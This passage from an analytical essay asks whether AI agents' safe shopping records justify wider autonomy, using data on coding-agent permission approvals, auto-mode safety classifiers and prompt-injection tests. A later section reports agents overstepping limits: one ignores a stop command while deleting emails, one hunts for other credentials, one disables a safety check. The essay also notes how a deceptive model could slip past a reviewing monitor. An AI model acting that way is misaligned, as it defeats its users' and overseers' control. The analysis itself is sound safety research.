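All of this assumes that cases are independent, new tasks resemble old ones, somebody reports every severe failure, and nobody adapts their attacks to the agent. Each assumption is doubtful for shopping and even more doubtful for other actions.

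Purchases by the same model are not very independent of one another. If the 3 million orders ran on 12 versions of a model, and a serious fault would show up throughout a version's orders or not at all, the record would contain only 12 independent cases. The upper bound on the chance that the next version has the fault would then be 22%.

An agent's record of buying protein powder and socks is mostly evidence about buying those things, so how far it carries over depends on how similar the new action is. Even within shopping, the limits that Shimizu and colleagues' system learned from one person's clothing choices were useless for hotels. Purchases also rule out some failures. If the shop enforces a $200 cap, an agent can't lose $10 million on an order, however poor its judgement, so its clean record is partly due to the cap.

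Incomplete reporting weakens the bound. If people report only one severe failure in ten, the bound becomes 30 ÷ n, and 3 million purchases with no reported severe failures can't rule out a failure rate of one in 100,000. At $10 million per failure, the upper bound on expected loss rises from $10 to $100 per action.

Attackers make past results less useful because they look for whatever still works. Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on Claude models running in auto mode, in which an automated check reviews the agent's actions. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the three models tested. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the success rate, but repeated attempts at the same scenario aren't independent. Counting only the 72 scenarios raises the bound to about 4%. The testers had also tuned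 the attacks on a different Claude model, so the result doesn't show how the newer models would fare against attacks tuned on them.

### Coding agents as a test of transfer

Coding agents offer a way to check whether the findings from shopping apply elsewhere. They run commands and change files on a programmer's computer. People have gradually given them more authority, and their makers have published more about approvals than any shop has.

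Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission prompts bypassed. Sixty-two percent of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

When Claude Code asks for permission, users approve 97% of its requests. That rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. Users may be better able to judge a plan than a command, or plans may be wrong more often than commands are dangerous.

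Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous permission request. A research vendor had 1,053 paid professional testers work on a coding task, and once in each session it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of that decline could reflect differences between testers rather than fatigue, because those who click quickly may reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

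Anthropic's 13.6% is far below the roughly 60% of overreach that people blocked in Yan's experiment when they had to approve every action. The two results are hard to compare directly, because Anthropic's testers read commands instead of plain descriptions and saw one dangerous request in a long run of ordinary ones. But an ordinary coding session looks more like Anthropic's test than Yan's, so approval would probably work less well for commands than it did for Yan's travel extras.

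Developers who carefully check an agent's code aren't reliably careful about approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully checked most or all of the agent's code, the share was 61%, not reliably different from the 67% among everyone else. Users were most careful about letting an agent read passwords and other sensitive files, but 21% still often approved that without close review.

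Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents didn't report more care either. Of these developers, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained when the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers working on systems whose failure could injure someone also reported less careful approval for six of the seven types of action. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and a quick approval may be sensible for a familiar command. Still, the survey doesn't support the hope that people will automatically become more careful as the stakes rise.

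Some people seem to give agents a lot of freedom whatever the job, which is the most worrying result for anyone extending authority from checkout. Wu and colleagues asked developers to rate how independently their agents worked in 11 activities, from writing documentation to security. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. Most of the rest was unexplained, so developers may well have adjusted to particular tasks in their own ways. A shopper who gets used to letting an agent buy things might give it the same freedom with her email, even though its record with purchases is little evidence that it can handle email.

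The rise in automatic approval can be read more favourably. Anthropic found that experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, and concluded that they had moved from approving each step to watching the work. That is plausible, but the interruptions mostly concern the quality of the work. The most common reason Anthropic found was to supply missing context or corrections, at 32%, followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task, and only 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

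Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that people may approve repeatedly because they are tired, and recommend that permission systems not treat repeated approval as a stable preference. They also want users to be able to reject an entire approach, because an agent that is refused one action can still try another way to reach the same end. A shopper has a similar problem if she refuses a particular seller and the agent offers the same unwanted product from a different shop.

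### When software does the approving

Anthropic and OpenAI have responded to careless approvals by having another model decide most requests. In Claude Code's auto mode, this model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it also doesn't see the web pages and files the agent has read, which makes it harder for instructions hidden in them to mislead both models. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026.

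The check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the test with 1,053 testers. Adding human review would have raised that only to 89.6%, because the testers caught just six of the 116 commands that the check missed. The two kinds of review therefore failed on many of the same commands, and multiplying their separate error rates would have overstated the protection.

In an earlier evaluation, the check did somewhat worse, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up" a set of proposed changes, for example, does not authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. The same problem arises in shopping, where asking for a coat doesn't mean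 agreeing to a final sale.

OpenAI's Codex takes a similar approach. It does most of its work in a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where it can act without asking, and a second agent reviews any action that needs to go outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 720 needed to go outside the sandbox, and each would have interrupted a person under manual approval. The reviewing agent approved 713. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

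The reviewing agent caught 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers have misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that it would not stop a model that deliberately hid its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do its damage inside the sandbox, where nobody reviews its actions.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and users of the two modes may have been doing different work. Both companies sell agents that are more useful when they stop less often, so independent tests on ordinary users' projects would be more convincing than any of these figures.

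The lesson from checkout that carries over best is probably that limits should work whether or not the agent or its user is paying attention. A sandbox restricts a coding agent much as a payment token restricts a buyer. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, but notes that the protection depends on setting up the sandbox correctly. That is harder than capping a payment, because a programmer's legitimate work often needs files outside the sandbox, while a $200 cap rarely interferes with buying a $60 pair of shoes. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests to leave the sandbox push users to turn it off.

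### Agents that exceeded their authority

Purchase data reveal little about the more alarming cases of 2026, in which agents acted outside the authority people had given them, including one that concerned the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In a smaller case that Yan mentions, a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her inbox and ignored her when she told it to stop. Others, in Anthropic's internal log, include an agent that met a login error and looked for other credentials, and one that failed a safety check and tried again with the check switched off. A shop's records contain the orders that agents placed but not the systems they tried to enter, so they don't provide the number of attempts that the rule of three requires. A shopping agent that finds a coat sold out also has few ways to force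 the sale, whereas an agent with passwords and a command line may have several ways round an obstacle. Even 3 million uneventful purchases would therefore give no useful upper bound on how often agents act outside their authority. The harm may also fall on the owners of the system an agent enters, who had no part in giving it the task.

### The case for extending authority step by step

People already give agents authority that nobody has tested. Some Claude Code users bypass every permission prompt, and Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's internal users had allowed all commands beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program it writes. Extending authority in small, planned steps would be safer, and checkout offers a pattern for doing so: a credential with a narrow use, an outside party that can refuse, a record the agent didn't write, and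 a way to undo mistakes.

Other agents could copy much of that pattern. An email agent might begin by delaying each message ten minutes before sending it, then write freely to people the user already knows, and only later to strangers. A banking agent might begin with transfers between the user's own accounts. At each step, the company would count the errors before going further. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* applies a similar principle to coding, letting low-risk actions proceed and stopping higher-risk ones for review.

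Developers seem to want this kind of arrangement. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade them to grant more autonomy, 66% of the 175 usable answers cited more reliable agents, but 59% cited the ability to limit, observe or reverse an agent's actions.

The reply is that this argument depends almost entirely on the safeguards. A ten-minute delay would make an email agent safer even if nobody had ever bought anything through ChatGPT, and the number of sales is almost irrelevant to whether an email agent should write to strangers. Companies may also let agents take new kinds of action before measuring how often they make mistakes in them. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps, although it described its published data as specific to Claude Code. It said it had used the findings to strengthen the feature in all its products, and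 the change may turn out well. But office work involves many more messages to other people than coding does, and the tests of dangerous commands don't cover messages.

### The case against using checkout as the starting point

At checkout, other people absorb or undo many of an agent's mistakes. Those protections disappear as agents move on to other work, but a user may keep the confidence she built over hundreds of cheap, returnable orders. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that people don't adjust an agent's freedom very much between activities.

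A gradual sequence can also contain a sudden jump. Even if an agent has bought many pairs of returnable shoes, its first email to a client cannot be taken back. Attackers will change their behaviour too, since a thief gains far more by redirecting a company's payments than by interfering with an order for a kettle. The most capable attackers might therefore appear only after agents have received wider authority and people have relaxed because of the earlier record. Many of the eventual victims, such as customers of a company whose software fails, would never have agreed to the experiment. Feng and colleagues note that some researchers go further and argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

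This is a convincing objection to treating purchases as grounds for letting agents take other kinds of action, but it doesn't rule out testing those actions directly. For example, deleting a draft from a file system that keeps the old version is less risky than buying a non-refundable ticket. Requiring a person to approve every action isn't a safe alternative if reviewers miss six out of seven dangerous commands.

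The objection still largely holds for bank transfers and production software, where a single error can be large and hard to reverse. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and its own experiment suggests they should do so before clicking through fifty other prompts.
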